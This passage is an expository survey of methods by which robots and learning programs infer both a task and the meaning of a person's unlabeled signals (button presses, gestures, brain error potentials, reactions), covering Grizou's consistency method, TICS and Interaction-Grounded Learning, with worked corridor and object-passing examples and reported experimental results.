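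Calibration avoids the circularity by establishing what a person's signals mean before the program learns the task. With a brain-computer interface, the person watches a device move and judges each movement, while the experimenter already knows which movements are correct and can label the recordings of her brain signals accordingly. A program then learns from these recordings to tell her "correct" from her "wrong". In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues put such a session at 30 to 40 minutes, during which the device does nothing useful for her.

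Grizou, Lopes, Oudeyer and colleagues developed a method for a learner that knows neither the task nor the meaning of the teacher's signals. It relies on the teacher guiding the learner towards one goal and using the same signal for the same meaning. For each possible task, the learner labels all the past signals with the meanings they would have if that task were the right one. It then keeps the task whose labels best fit the signals.

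### Two unmarked buttons

Suppose the teacher in the corridor has two buttons, A and B. She presses one after a correct step (towards the target) and the other after a wrong step (away from it). The robot knows this, but it doesn't know which button means "correct". Any of the five cells may be the target, and the episode now continues after the robot reaches it, so the robot can't identify the target by whether the episode ends. The robot starts in cell 3 and takes four steps.

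| Step | Button | If the target is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 | If it is 4 | If it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | B | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 to 3 | A | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 to 4 | A | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 to 5 | B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

A target remains possible if each button keeps one label throughout the target's column and the two buttons have different labels. After two steps, all five targets remain possible, because A can mean "correct" if the target is 3, 4 or 5 and "wrong" if it is 1 or 2. The step to cell 4 rules out only cell 3, because A would have meant "correct" once and "wrong" once if that were the target. The step to cell 5 rules out cells 1, 2 and 5. Only cell 4 is left, and the robot has also learned that A means "correct".

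If the teacher presses the wrong button one time in ten, the same four presses give cell 4 a probability of 69% and each of the other cells about 8%. A robot that knew the meaning of the buttons from the start would give cell 4 a probability of 82%. The robot here can still learn without knowing the meanings, but it learns more slowly.

*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) turned the method into a puzzle. A vault opens to a four-digit code, and its screen shows some digits in yellow and the others in grey. The user presses a button to indicate the colour of the digit she has in mind, but the buttons are unmarked and she decides which of them mean yellow. For each possible digit, the program labels her presses with the colours that digit had at the time, and it looks for the digit that gives the most consistent labels. In a harder version, she clicks anywhere on part of the screen instead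 of pressing buttons. Visitors could watch Grizou enter the code as often as they wanted and could see all the information available to the program. Their challenge was to work out how the program used it.

### Why moving is sometimes not enough

The teacher's signals can be consistent with more than one target. Suppose the target must be cell 1 or cell 5, and the teacher presses A after every step to the right and B after every step to the left. The robot can conclude that the target is cell 5 and A means "correct", or that the target is cell 1 and A means "wrong". Both conclusions fit the teacher's response to any step, so taking more steps would not help the robot choose between them.

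To break the tie, the robot needs an action that is either correct under both hypotheses or wrong under both. Standing still in cell 3 is wrong whether the target is cell 1 or cell 5. If the teacher presses B when the robot does this, B means "wrong", so A means "correct" and the target is cell 5.

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for the two ends of a one-dimensional grid and suggests adding a "stop" action that is valid only at the target. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that the brain's responses to errors have more power on average than its responses to correct actions. The program multiplies each hypothesis's score by the average power of the signals that the hypothesis labels "wrong",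 divided by the average power of those it labels "correct". In the corridor, this would be like knowing that the teacher presses harder when she disapproves. This settles the tie by giving the learner some knowledge of the signals in advance.

### Signals that are never quite the same twice

Every press of button A is identical, but a spoken word or a brain response varies slightly each time, so the learner can no longer check whether the same signal always gets the same label. Instead, it records each signal as a list of numbers, called features, and trains a separate classifier for each task hypothesis. The classifier describes the signals labelled "correct" by one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and those labelled "wrong" by another. The two distributions should be well separated under the true hypothesis, whereas a false hypothesis puts some signals in the wrong group, which makes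 the distributions overlap.

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* measures the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient $\rho$, which is 0 for distributions with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. If the two groups have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_w$, and $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariances, then

$$\rho = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \tfrac18(\mu_c-\mu_w)^{\top}\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_w) + \tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\bar\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_c\,\det\Sigma_w}}$$

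Suppose each signal is a single number that averages +2 when the teacher means "correct" and −2 when she means "wrong", with a standard deviation of 1. With the true labels, $\rho$ is 0.14. It rises to 0.88 if a quarter of the signals in each group belong in the other, and to 1 if half do. Swapping every label returns it to 0.14, so the true labels and the fully swapped labels tie, which is another form of the tie between cells 1 and 5.

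The coefficient works well with few signals, but Iturrate and colleagues report that this first algorithm sometimes failed because its estimates were overconfident. They used a different score, which *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* had introduced. The learner sets one signal aside, trains the classifier on the rest and checks how well it predicts the missing one. It repeats this for every signal. If $\xi$ is the task hypothesis, $e_i$ the signal after action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $D_{-i}$ the record of all the other signals, the score for $M$ signals is

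$$P(D \mid \xi) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l, \xi, D_{-i})\; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, \xi)$$

Here $l$ is either "correct" or "wrong". The last factor is the probability that the teacher would give that verdict if $\xi$ were her goal, allowing for occasional mistakes. Setting a signal aside matters because a classifier with many features and few examples can fit almost any labels it is trained on, including false ones. Iturrate and colleagues also replaced the bell curve with one that gives outlying signals more probability, so that a single misjudged movement would not ruin the score.

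In the 2014 simulations, Grizou and colleagues accepted a hypothesis once it was at least nine times as likely as the next most likely one. The learner then goes to the target, and the teacher chooses a new one. The learner now has a reliable label for every past signal, so all the hypotheses about the next task start from the same labelled examples. From then on, the learner is in much the same position as one that has been calibrated.

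### Choosing actions that settle both questions

A robot that knows what the buttons mean can learn most from steps that would be correct for one target and wrong for another. If it doesn't know the meanings, these may be the least useful steps. In the corridor with targets 1 and 5, a step to the right is correct under one hypothesis and wrong under the other, but both predict that the teacher will press A. Standing still is wrong under both hypotheses, but one predicts B and the other A. The robot should therefore prefer actions for which the hypotheses predict different signals, whether or not they differ on whether the action is correct.

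*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* defines the uncertainty of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$U(s,a) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S_{ij}(s,a)\,p(\xi_i)\,p(\xi_j)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the signals that hypotheses $i$ and $j$ predict. Let it be 1 for the same button and 0 for different ones, and let the two targets be equally likely. A step to the right then scores −1 and standing still scores −0.5, so the robot stands still. A planner treats the score as a temporary reward and seeks out uncertain situations until one target is likely enough.

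Another example in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* is a T-shaped world with a possible target at each end of the bar. Moving up and down the trunk shows what the signals mean but not where the target is. Moving along the bar alone leaves both unknown, as in the corridor, so the robot has to move along both the trunk and the bar.

Grizou and colleagues compared ways of choosing actions in simulations with brain signals from ten people. A robot that always headed for the most likely target never identified it within 400 steps, because it explored too little. One that considered only its uncertainty about the task also did badly. Considering uncertainty about both the task and the meaning of the signals worked best, although moving at random also did fairly well in their small grid. Planning should help more in a large maze, where a robot would be less likely to come across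 informative situations by chance, but they didn't test this.

### From spoken words to brain signals

The first test of the method without any known signals was *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, by Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013). A robot arm had to arrange cubes in a pattern that only the teacher knew. The teacher could choose her own words for feedback, such as "dog" for "correct" and "cat" for "incorrect". The evaluation used recorded words and a simulated robot. The robot learned both the task and the meanings of the words, and it learned later tasks faster by reusing those meanings. The method also worked when the unknown words were guidance, such as "go left", instead of feedback. Unknown words also helped a robot that already understood some of its instructions.

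The brain-computer interface studies used signals that people produce involuntarily. When an outcome differs from what a person expects, her brain produces an error-related potential, a brief change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect. She only has to watch a cursor and judge its moves.

In the 2014 study, four people did this while a cursor moved around a five-by-five grid. Every three seconds, the cursor moved one cell or indicated that it had reached the target. The program extracted 34 features from the half-second of brain activity that began 0.2 seconds after each action. Each person did five runs of 200 actions, with a new target each time. The program identified the correct target among the 25 cells in all 20 runs, after an average of 85 actions (range 47 to 157). Grizou and colleagues compare this with the 300 to 600 examples that earlier systems needed for calibration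 alone.

Iturrate and colleagues tested the revised algorithm with eight people in sessions of 500 actions, or about 50 minutes. Whenever the cursor reached a target, a new target was set. They then used the recorded signals to simulate a system that was calibrated before use, and stopped each person's calibration when more examples no longer improved the classifier.

| Average per person | Without calibration | Simulated calibration |
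|---|---|---|
| Examples before use | 0 | 202 |
| Steps to the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 steps | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 steps | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Without calibration, people reached their first target in about half the time. Later targets took only about 60 steps each, which supports the claim that the learner can reuse what it has learned about the signals. (The 165 steps are not directly comparable with the 85 in the earlier study, which counted only the steps until the program was confident.)

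But skipping calibration also led to more mistakes. More than one in six of the targets the cursor reached were wrong, compared with about one in forty in the simulation. On these averages, skipping calibration is worthwhile only if a wrong target does less harm than about two correct ones do good. That trade-off may be acceptable for a game but not for a wheelchair. Results also varied widely between participants, from 16 correct targets for one to two correct and two wrong for another.

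Iturrate and colleagues offer several explanations for the errors. The classifier is unreliable at first, and a system that reaches more targets has more chances to fail. The program also sometimes moves the cursor to learn about the signals instead of to approach the target, which may confuse the person judging the movements. They suggest a few minutes of ordinary calibration before the program begins to calibrate itself, which would also give users time to get used to the task.

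Three of the eight participants had taken part in an earlier study with ordinary calibration, which had needed 417 examples on average. Their signals and the classifier's accuracy were similar in both studies. With self-calibration, they reached about eight targets in the time that ordinary calibration had taken. Both studies used real sessions, but three people are too few to show that self-calibration does not harm the signals.

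The method's performance depends on signal quality. In simulations with artificial signals, Grizou and colleagues found that it could not identify a target within 500 steps when even a classifier trained on the true labels would have been less than 60% accurate. The number of features made little difference. With recorded brain signals, the first target the method identified was always correct. Systems with a fixed calibration of 200 to 400 steps got their first target wrong about a quarter of the time with the best signals, and more often with poorer ones, partly because they stopped updating their classifiers after calibration.

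### Explaining a gesture with a nod

With the consistency method, the robot has to work out the task and all the meanings at once. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) makes the problem easier by also giving the robot evaluative feedback it already understands (such as a nod or a shake of the head), a programmed reward, or both. The robot could learn the task from these alone, but it learns faster by also using the teacher's gestures, which are instructions of unknown meaning. It needs no list of possible tasks.

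Their system, TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), is named after its four parts. The task model learns which actions are good in each state, the contingency model records which gesture the teacher made there, and the instruction model learns which action each gesture stands for. The shaping component then follows either the task model or the instruction model, whichever ranks its top action more clearly above the others.

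The task model keeps a number $p(s,a)$ for its preference for action $a$ in state $s$. If the teacher made gesture $i$ in that state and then gives feedback $f$ of +1 or −1, the robot changes two preferences by the same amount:

$$p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \beta f, \qquad p(i,a) \leftarrow p(i,a) + \beta f$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate. When the robot learns from a programmed reward, the temporal-difference error replaces $f$. This error measures how much better or worse things went than the robot predicted.

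Suppose the target in the corridor is cell 4, and the teacher points the same way whenever the robot is in cell 1, 2 or 3. The robot steps right from cell 2 and she nods. It now prefers to step right in cell 2 and has begun to read the gesture as "step right". When she points while it is in cell 1, it can follow the gesture without having tried any action there. The tie between opposite meanings doesn't arise, because the robot knows what a nod means.

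The gain is largest when the same action is right in many states. The larger of the two robot tasks that Najar and colleagues tested had 864 states and nine actions, so a robot without gestures might have to learn 7,776 preferences. With one gesture per action, it has to remember a gesture for each state and learn 81 preferences for the gestures, or 945 items in all.

In simulations with perfect feedback, gestures cut the number of steps within which 99% of runs learned the task from 503 to 103 for object sorting and from 393 to 39 for a maze. The maximum number of signals the teacher had to give in any run fell from 563 to 159 for sorting and from 568 to 227 for the maze. Gestures still helped when fewer than about 30% of them were wrong.

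But gestures could slow learning if the robot learned only from a programmed reward. In the maze, two routes were often equally short. If the teacher pointed along one and the robot had already found the other, the robot was still rewarded for its route and learned the wrong meaning for her gesture. When she gestured in only half of the states, learning took 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without any gestures. The problem disappeared when she also gave feedback, because she could shake her head when the robot took the route she had not meant.

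The researchers also tested a simplified version on a Baxter robot that sorted objects on a table, using nods, head shakes and hand gestures but no programmed reward. With 72 states, the robot learned the task within 17 minutes with gestures and within 36 without them. With 864 states, it took up to 24 minutes with gestures and had not fully learned the task after an hour without them. The teacher was the first author, who knew how the system worked and used exactly one gesture per action. A screen on the robot's head showed him the gesture it had stored for each state, so he knew when to repeat or correct one. The method can work on a real robot, but an untrained teacher would probably be less consistent.

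### What the learner has to know in advance

The consistency method replaces calibration with assumptions, and the most restrictive is that the true task is on a known, finite list. Suppose the target is cell 4 but the robot's list contains only cells 1 and 5. As long as the robot stays in cells 1 to 4, the teacher presses A when it steps right and B when it steps left or stands still in cell 3. These presses fit cell 5 perfectly, so the robot becomes confident and goes there. The acceptance rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so high confidence shows only that a target is the best on the list. When the teacher presses B after the step from cell 4 to cell 5, the robot records that press as an example of "correct" and carries the mistake over to the next task.

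Grizou's overview reports extensions to continuous spaces and to an unlimited number of tasks. Other methods rely on different regularities. In a P300 speller, letters flash on a screen, and only flashes that include the user's chosen letter evoke a particular brain response. Kindermans and colleagues used the expected proportion of these flashes, one in six, and knowledge of which letters tend to follow one another. *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2017) also uses known proportions, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) replaces the list of tasks with statistical assumptions about how signals relate to a hidden reward. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) also addresses how to find what a person has in mind without labelled signals.

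The learner also has to know which set of meanings applies, for example whether the teacher's words are feedback ("correct" or "wrong") or directions. A learner could instead test both sets for consistency, and Grizou reports a version that considers several such interaction frames. More possible meanings require more examples, so Grizou and colleagues recommend keeping the number of meanings small with brain signals. TICS is similarly restricted, since its robot knows that a gesture is an instruction and can recognise only gestures from a fixed set.

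Even a consistent teacher can mislead the learner if she judges by a different rule from the one the learner assumes. Many participants in the dog-training experiments praised the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking. Suppose the teacher in the corridor presses A whenever the robot ends a step within one cell of the target, cell 4, and B otherwise. The four steps in the table then earn B, A, A and A. A learner that assumes each signal judges the direction of a step will find that these signals fit a target in cell 5 if A means "correct", or in cell 1 or 2 if A means "wrong". It will rule out cell 4, the true target.

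The teacher's goal and signals must also stay consistent over time. Iturrate and colleagues warn that switching targets before the cursor has reached the current one could greatly delay learning or leave many signals with false labels. Brain signals also change on their own. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, note that researchers still know little about how context affects the detection of error signals, especially when a person is multitasking.

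A learner can cope with some drift in the teacher's signals by discarding old ones. After the first target, the 2014 program kept only the last 250 signals. When Grizou and colleagues abruptly switched it to signals from a different task, it recovered as long as a classifier trained on the old signals still classified more than 70% of the new ones correctly. But those signals were recordings, so they could not change in response to what the learner did. A person who thinks the learner has misunderstood her may start to signal differently, and her signals and the learner's interpretation of them would then both be changing during the task.

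## Inferring a hidden reward from a person's reactions

The consistency method needs a list of possible tasks, which a designer could not write for a home speaker that may have to respond to almost anything. *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, a 2021 paper by Xie, Langford and colleagues, describes a method that needs no list. The learner never sees the reward, but treats a person's reaction as evidence of it, relying on three assumptions about how the reaction and the reward are related.

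In each round, the learner observes a context $x$, chooses one of $K$ actions $a$, and observes a reaction $y$, such as a gesture, a click or a brain signal. The action also earns a latent reward $r$, which is 1 if the person got what she wanted and 0 if not. The learner never observes $r$. Rounds are independent, so an action doesn't affect later ones.

Suppose a woman who cannot use her hands has ten objects in front of her. She asks a robot for one of them in a language it doesn't know. The robot passes her an object, and she hums or clicks her tongue. Her request is the context, the robot's choice of object is the action, and the hum or click is the reaction. The robot doesn't know what her words refer to or whether a hum means she is pleased.

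### A policy and a decoder

The learner trains a policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ together with a reward decoder $\psi(y)$, which estimates from each reaction $y$ the probability that $r$ was 1. The researchers measure how much more decoded reward a policy earns than one known to be bad, usually one that chooses at random. They need this comparison because a decoder that treats every reaction as success would give any policy a score of 1.

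Let $V(\pi)$ be the true success rate of a policy and $V(\pi,\psi)$ its average decoded reward. Under the assumptions below,

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0]$$

The learner can estimate the left side from what it observes. The first factor on the right is the policy's true advantage over random choice, and $\Delta\psi$ measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. If the robot always passes the right object and decodes a hum as 1 and a click as 0, the gain is $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$. If the decoder treats every reaction as success, $\Delta\psi = 0$ and the gain is 0.

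### What each assumption buys

The reaction has to depend on the reward, meaning that $P(y \mid r=1)$ differs from $P(y \mid r=0)$. Some decoder then has $\Delta\psi > 0$. If the woman hums half the time whatever she receives, $\Delta\psi$ is 0 for every decoder and the robot can't learn from her reactions.

Given the reward, the reaction must not depend on the context or the action ($y \perp (x,a) \mid r$). The gain splits into two factors only under this assumption, which ensures that a decoder's mistakes affect all policies equally, so the learner can still rank them correctly. Suppose the woman names whatever object she receives before she hums or clicks. The robot could decode her word for "cup" as success and pass her the cup every time. It would then hear that word in every round, compared with one round in ten when choosing at random, for a gain of 0.9. This ties with the correct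 solution. If the robot also mishears one hum or click in ten, the correct solution gains only 0.72, less than the false one.

Finally, random actions must rarely succeed. Otherwise, the learner cannot tell "good" from "bad", because the gain is also positive when both factors are negative. A robot that decodes clicks as success and always passes the wrong object gains exactly $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$. Whether this exceeds the gain from the correct solution depends on how many of the ten objects would satisfy her.

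| Objects that would satisfy her | Hums in random trials | Clicks in random trials | Gain if hums mean success | Gain if clicks mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When only one object is right, the robot can raise the share of hums from 10% to 100%, but the share of clicks only from 90% to 100%. It therefore takes the hum, the rarer reaction, as a sign of success. When seven objects are right, clicks are rarer and their share can rise further, so the robot takes the click as the sign of success and learns to pass only the three objects she doesn't want.

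The formal version of the assumption is

$$\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi^* \ge V(\pi_{\text{bad}}) + \eta$$

where the asterisks mark the best policy and decoder, and $\eta$ is a positive margin. If both are perfect, random actions have to succeed less than half the time. If the best available policy succeeds only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 30%. With two actions, one of which is right, the condition can never hold. The robot in the corridor, which can step only left or right, could not use rarity to learn what the teacher's buttons mean.

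The learner cannot tell from the reactions whether success is rare. If a woman hums at seven objects and clicks at the other three, the hum could mean that an object is acceptable, or the click could mean that it is what she wants. The data are the same in both cases, so the designer has to know beforehand that success is rare.

Counting reactions is not enough either, even when success is rare. The 2021 paper proves this with ten versions of a task in which the learner guesses one of ten labels. In version 3, for example, a right guess produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess produces a picture of another digit. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every version, and a program that only sorts the pictures into groups cannot tell the versions apart. A learner that relates reactions to contexts and actions can identify version 3, because only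 the 3 becomes more common when the learner guesses correctly.

### The E2G algorithm

The paper's algorithm, Explore-Exploit Ground learning (E2G), repeats three steps:

1. Take one action at random and store the context, the action and the reaction.
2. Using all the random trials so far, find the policy and decoder with the highest average value of $K\,\psi(y)\,\pi(a \mid x) - \psi(y)$.
3. Follow that policy for $n$ rounds without storing the reactions, then return to step 1.

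The expression in step 2 estimates the gain. Its factor $K$ corrects for the fact that a random trial tries each action only $1/K$ of the time. $n$ is 0 until the learner has enough data to rule out the inverted solution, so until then it only explores. After that, $n$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of random trials.

The main guarantee limits the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best policy:

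$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\Delta\psi^*} + \frac{K^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. In the long run, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Learning takes longer if reactions are less informative (a small $\Delta\psi^*$) or if the correct solution is only slightly better than the inverted one (a small $\eta$).

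The guarantee assumes that step 2 finds the best pair. In practice, training could easily get stuck on the inverted solution, a local optimum, so the researchers restarted training whenever the gain stayed too low. They also reversed the decoder if it labelled more than half of the random trials as successes.

In a test on handwritten digits, the learner saw a digit and guessed which it was. The reaction was a picture of a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random trials, the learner classified 82.2% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that saw the correct label for every digit reached 90.6%. The scores of the two learners without labels had standard deviations of more than 4 points over 16 runs, so hiding the reward made little difference in this test.

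The pictures depended only on whether the guess was right, so the independence assumption held by design. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep that assumption but enforce it during training, to cope with noisier reactions. If $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward, they choose the decoder that minimises

$$I(Y; X, A \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(X, A; R_\psi)$$

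Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the information the reaction still provides about the context and action once the decoded reward is known, and it is 0 if the assumption holds. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action, which rules out trivial decoders and limits fitting to noise. Hu and colleagues report better results than the original method when reactions are noisy.

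### Reactions that reveal the action

A person's brain response to a number on a screen depends on the number itself as well as on whether it is the one they had in mind. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) therefore drop the assumption that the reaction is independent of the action. They assume only that the reaction does not depend on the context, given the action and the reward ($y \perp x \mid (a,r)$).

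Their learner trains a separate decoder for each action. Among the rounds in which the robot passed the cup, the woman always says "cup", so the word reveals nothing, but whether she hums or clicks still depends on what she asked for. For each action, the learner trains a predictor $f(x,a)$ of the reward from the request and a decoder $\psi(y,a)$ of the reward from the reaction. It chooses the pair that maximises

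$$\mathbb{E}[f\psi] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi]$$

This is the covariance of the two, so it is large when requests and reactions vary together. Reversing both $f$ and $\psi$ leaves it unchanged, so it does not determine which reactions mean "good" and which mean "bad", and this ambiguity arises separately for each action. To resolve it, the designer has to know, for every action, a way of choosing it that succeeds either clearly less or clearly more than half the time. Random choice is enough if each object is right for fewer than half of the requests.

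Xie and colleagues proved that the resulting policy approaches the best one as data accumulate. They then turned 271 classification datasets into tasks where the reaction consisted of two numbers, the chosen action and the hidden reward. A learner that saw the true reward averaged 58.0% accuracy, the new method 35.7% and the 2021 method 15.7%. Always choosing the same action would have scored 25.3%, so the 2021 method did worse than not learning. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method reached 50.1%, compared with 58.4% for the learner that saw the true reward.

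They also simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of 7, 8 or 9 while the learner guesses the number. The simulated reaction mixed the brain's response to seeing the guess with its response to a match or mismatch. The new method guessed correctly 89% of the time with 1% noise, 77% with 5% and 64% with 10%. The 2021 method stayed at about a third, no better than chance.

### Reactions that differ between people

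Both methods still assume that everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, argue that this is unrealistic for services that recommend news or videos. They cite a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, so a click doesn't always mean approval. Their version lets the reaction depend on the person, who is part of the context, but assumes that the action has no further effect on it once the context and reward are fixed ($y \perp a \mid (x,r)$). One person may hum when pleased and another may click, as long as each does so for every object that pleases them.

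The learner can no longer compare reactions across people, so it tries to predict its own action from the person and her reaction. Suppose the robot passes objects at random to a woman who always wants the same one of the ten. Before she reacts, each object has a 10% chance of being the one it passed. The reaction she gives to success identifies the right object with certainty. Her reaction to failure leaves nine objects, each with a probability of 11%. The learner records a success if

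$$P(a \mid x,y) > 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

In this example the threshold is 20%, so the robot reads both reactions correctly, and it would also do so for someone who clicks when pleased. But the rule still depends on satisfactory objects being rare. If seven objects would satisfy her, each has a probability of 14% after a success, while each of the three wrong ones has a probability of 33% after a failure, so the robot again reads her reactions backwards.

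Maghakian and colleagues ran into a related problem with data from a real recommendation service. Their learner sometimes tried to provoke clearly negative reactions. People ignore most of what a service shows them, so annoyance can be as rare as pleasure, and a method that looks for rare reactions cannot tell the two apart. They added a third reward value, −1 for dissatisfaction, and gave the learner some signals known to be negative. This gives the learner a small part of the knowledge that calibration would have supplied.

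In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half of the users gave the words the opposite meanings from the other half, and the method correctly sorted the users into two groups and the words into two groups. Maghakian and colleagues gave no guarantee for the method, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first one in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, with regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as E2G.

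The proof requires success to be rare in every context, not just on average. In any context, the success rates of the $K$ actions must sum to at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha < K/2$. The best action must also succeed with probability at least $\theta$, where $\theta > \alpha/(K-\alpha)$. When one object in ten is right, $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are both 1, which easily meets the second condition because $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$ is 1/9.

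They also replace the sharp threshold with a ramp, because near a threshold a small error in the estimated probability can change the decoded reward from 1 to 0. In the example with one right object, their theory would put the threshold at a probability of 1, so an estimate of 0.9 would count as failure. The ramp rises from 0 at a probability of 0.56 to 1 at a probability of 1, so the same estimate gets a reward of about 0.78. With exact probabilities, the ramp never overstates an action's reward and is correct for the best action, so the learner still finds the best policy.

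In the digit test, a correct guess produced a picture of the next digit up, and a wrong guess produced a picture of the next digit down. A picture of a 5 therefore meant success if the learner had been looking at a 4 and failure if it had been looking at a 6. A learner that kept adjusting its policy as it acted reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with a sharp threshold. One that explored first and then fixed its policy reached 75.9% with the ramp and 72.6% with the threshold. The paper reports that the ramp clearly improved accuracy, but there were only four trials of each, and the differences are smaller than the variation between trials.

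### When the reaction comes only at the end

A chat assistant may ask several questions before it makes a booking, and the user may react only to the booking. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction to one action per round. The learner takes a fixed number of steps and sees one reaction at the end. Given the context, the final state and the reward, that reaction must not depend on the earlier steps or the last action.

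When a task has several steps, the learner may end up in a state where its last action makes no difference. For example, if an assistant has completely misunderstood a request, every booking it can offer is equally bad. The person's reaction then doesn't depend on which action the learner took, so the learner can recognise such a state but can't tell whether its actions there are all good or all bad. The designer therefore has to supply the state's expected reward in advance. In the other final states, success has to be rare, as before.

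The learner first learns how to reach each final state and discards those it can rarely reach. It then acts at random in the remaining states, learns to predict its last action from the reaction, and uses the decoded rewards to improve the whole policy. The extra exploration raises the regret bound to about $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average loss takes 16 times as many episodes instead of eight.

The researchers tested the method on an artificial task with three steps and five actions, where the reaction equalled the reward in one context and its opposite in another. The learner's average reward approached 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. In a second test, the learner asked a question and then booked a restaurant or a film, and its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. Finding a way to reach every possible conversation would take too much computation, so the learner explored in a simpler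 way in this test, and the result doesn't directly test the algorithm with the guarantee.

### Simulated reactions and real people

The paper calls the booking test's dataset real, but only the requests, correct questions and correct bookings came from existing dialogue collections. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the users' final reactions after being told whether the user was satisfied. The learner's decoder started from the same model, so it already understood the language of the reactions and had probably learned to write similar ones. In a similar test in the 2024 paper, one language model plays the users and another, already trained on English, interprets their comments. These tests show that a language model can turn comments into a useful reward, which is plausible given how easily a model recognised satisfaction in the tangram game. They are weak evidence that a learner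 can work out the meaning of reactions it doesn't already understand.

The tests with digits come closer to that problem, because the learner starts without knowing what the pictures mean. But their designers generated each reaction to fit the assumption their algorithm makes. Such a test can show that an algorithm works when its assumption holds, but it can't show that people's reactions satisfy that assumption. The 2021 paper considers independence reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has her own words for approval and disapproval, but not for raw brain signals, because each moment in them resembles the one before. It suggests removing such patterns from the signals first.

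The number of reactions is also unrealistic for one person. At three seconds each, the 60,000 random trials in the first digit test would take 50 hours, and with ten options, the teacher would get the wrong result nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues' booking test needed only 500 requests with random choices, but its decoder began with a language model's knowledge.

People's feedback also changes as the learner improves, as it did in the dog-training experiments. All of these versions let a reaction depend on the current context, action or final state, but not on how well the learner has done lately. Fading praise makes successes harder to detect but doesn't make them look like failures. But if the woman starts clicking instead of humming at an acceptable object because she now expects a better one, the same object gets opposite reactions at different times, and the learner cannot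 represent the change.

The data from the recommendation service are the best evidence here about real people, and they showed that annoyance could be confused with pleasure, a failure the simulations had missed. But the data record only what users did, and you can't tell from a click whether the user was satisfied. In the brain-computer interface studies, by contrast, the experimenters knew each person's target.

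All of these methods also assume the person reacts without trying to make herself understood. The 2021 paper mentions that she might adjust her reactions to help the learner interpret them, but leaves this for future work.

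## Codes that teacher and learner work out between them

If a teacher changes her signals whenever the learner misreads them, the learner has no fixed code to discover. Two people can still settle on a code in about twenty minutes, even if neither knows at the start what any signal means.

### Ten buttons and twelve blocks

Experimental semiotics studies how people in a laboratory develop new ways of communicating when they cannot use a shared language. Researchers can also observe languages emerging outside the laboratory, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but *Shared intentionality modulates interpersonal neural synchronization at the establishment of communication system* points out that they lack the control there to tell which conditions matter. Participants in laboratory studies usually draw, gesture or move. According to *Creating a communication system from scratch*, their signs at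 first resemble what they stand for and become more symbolic with use.

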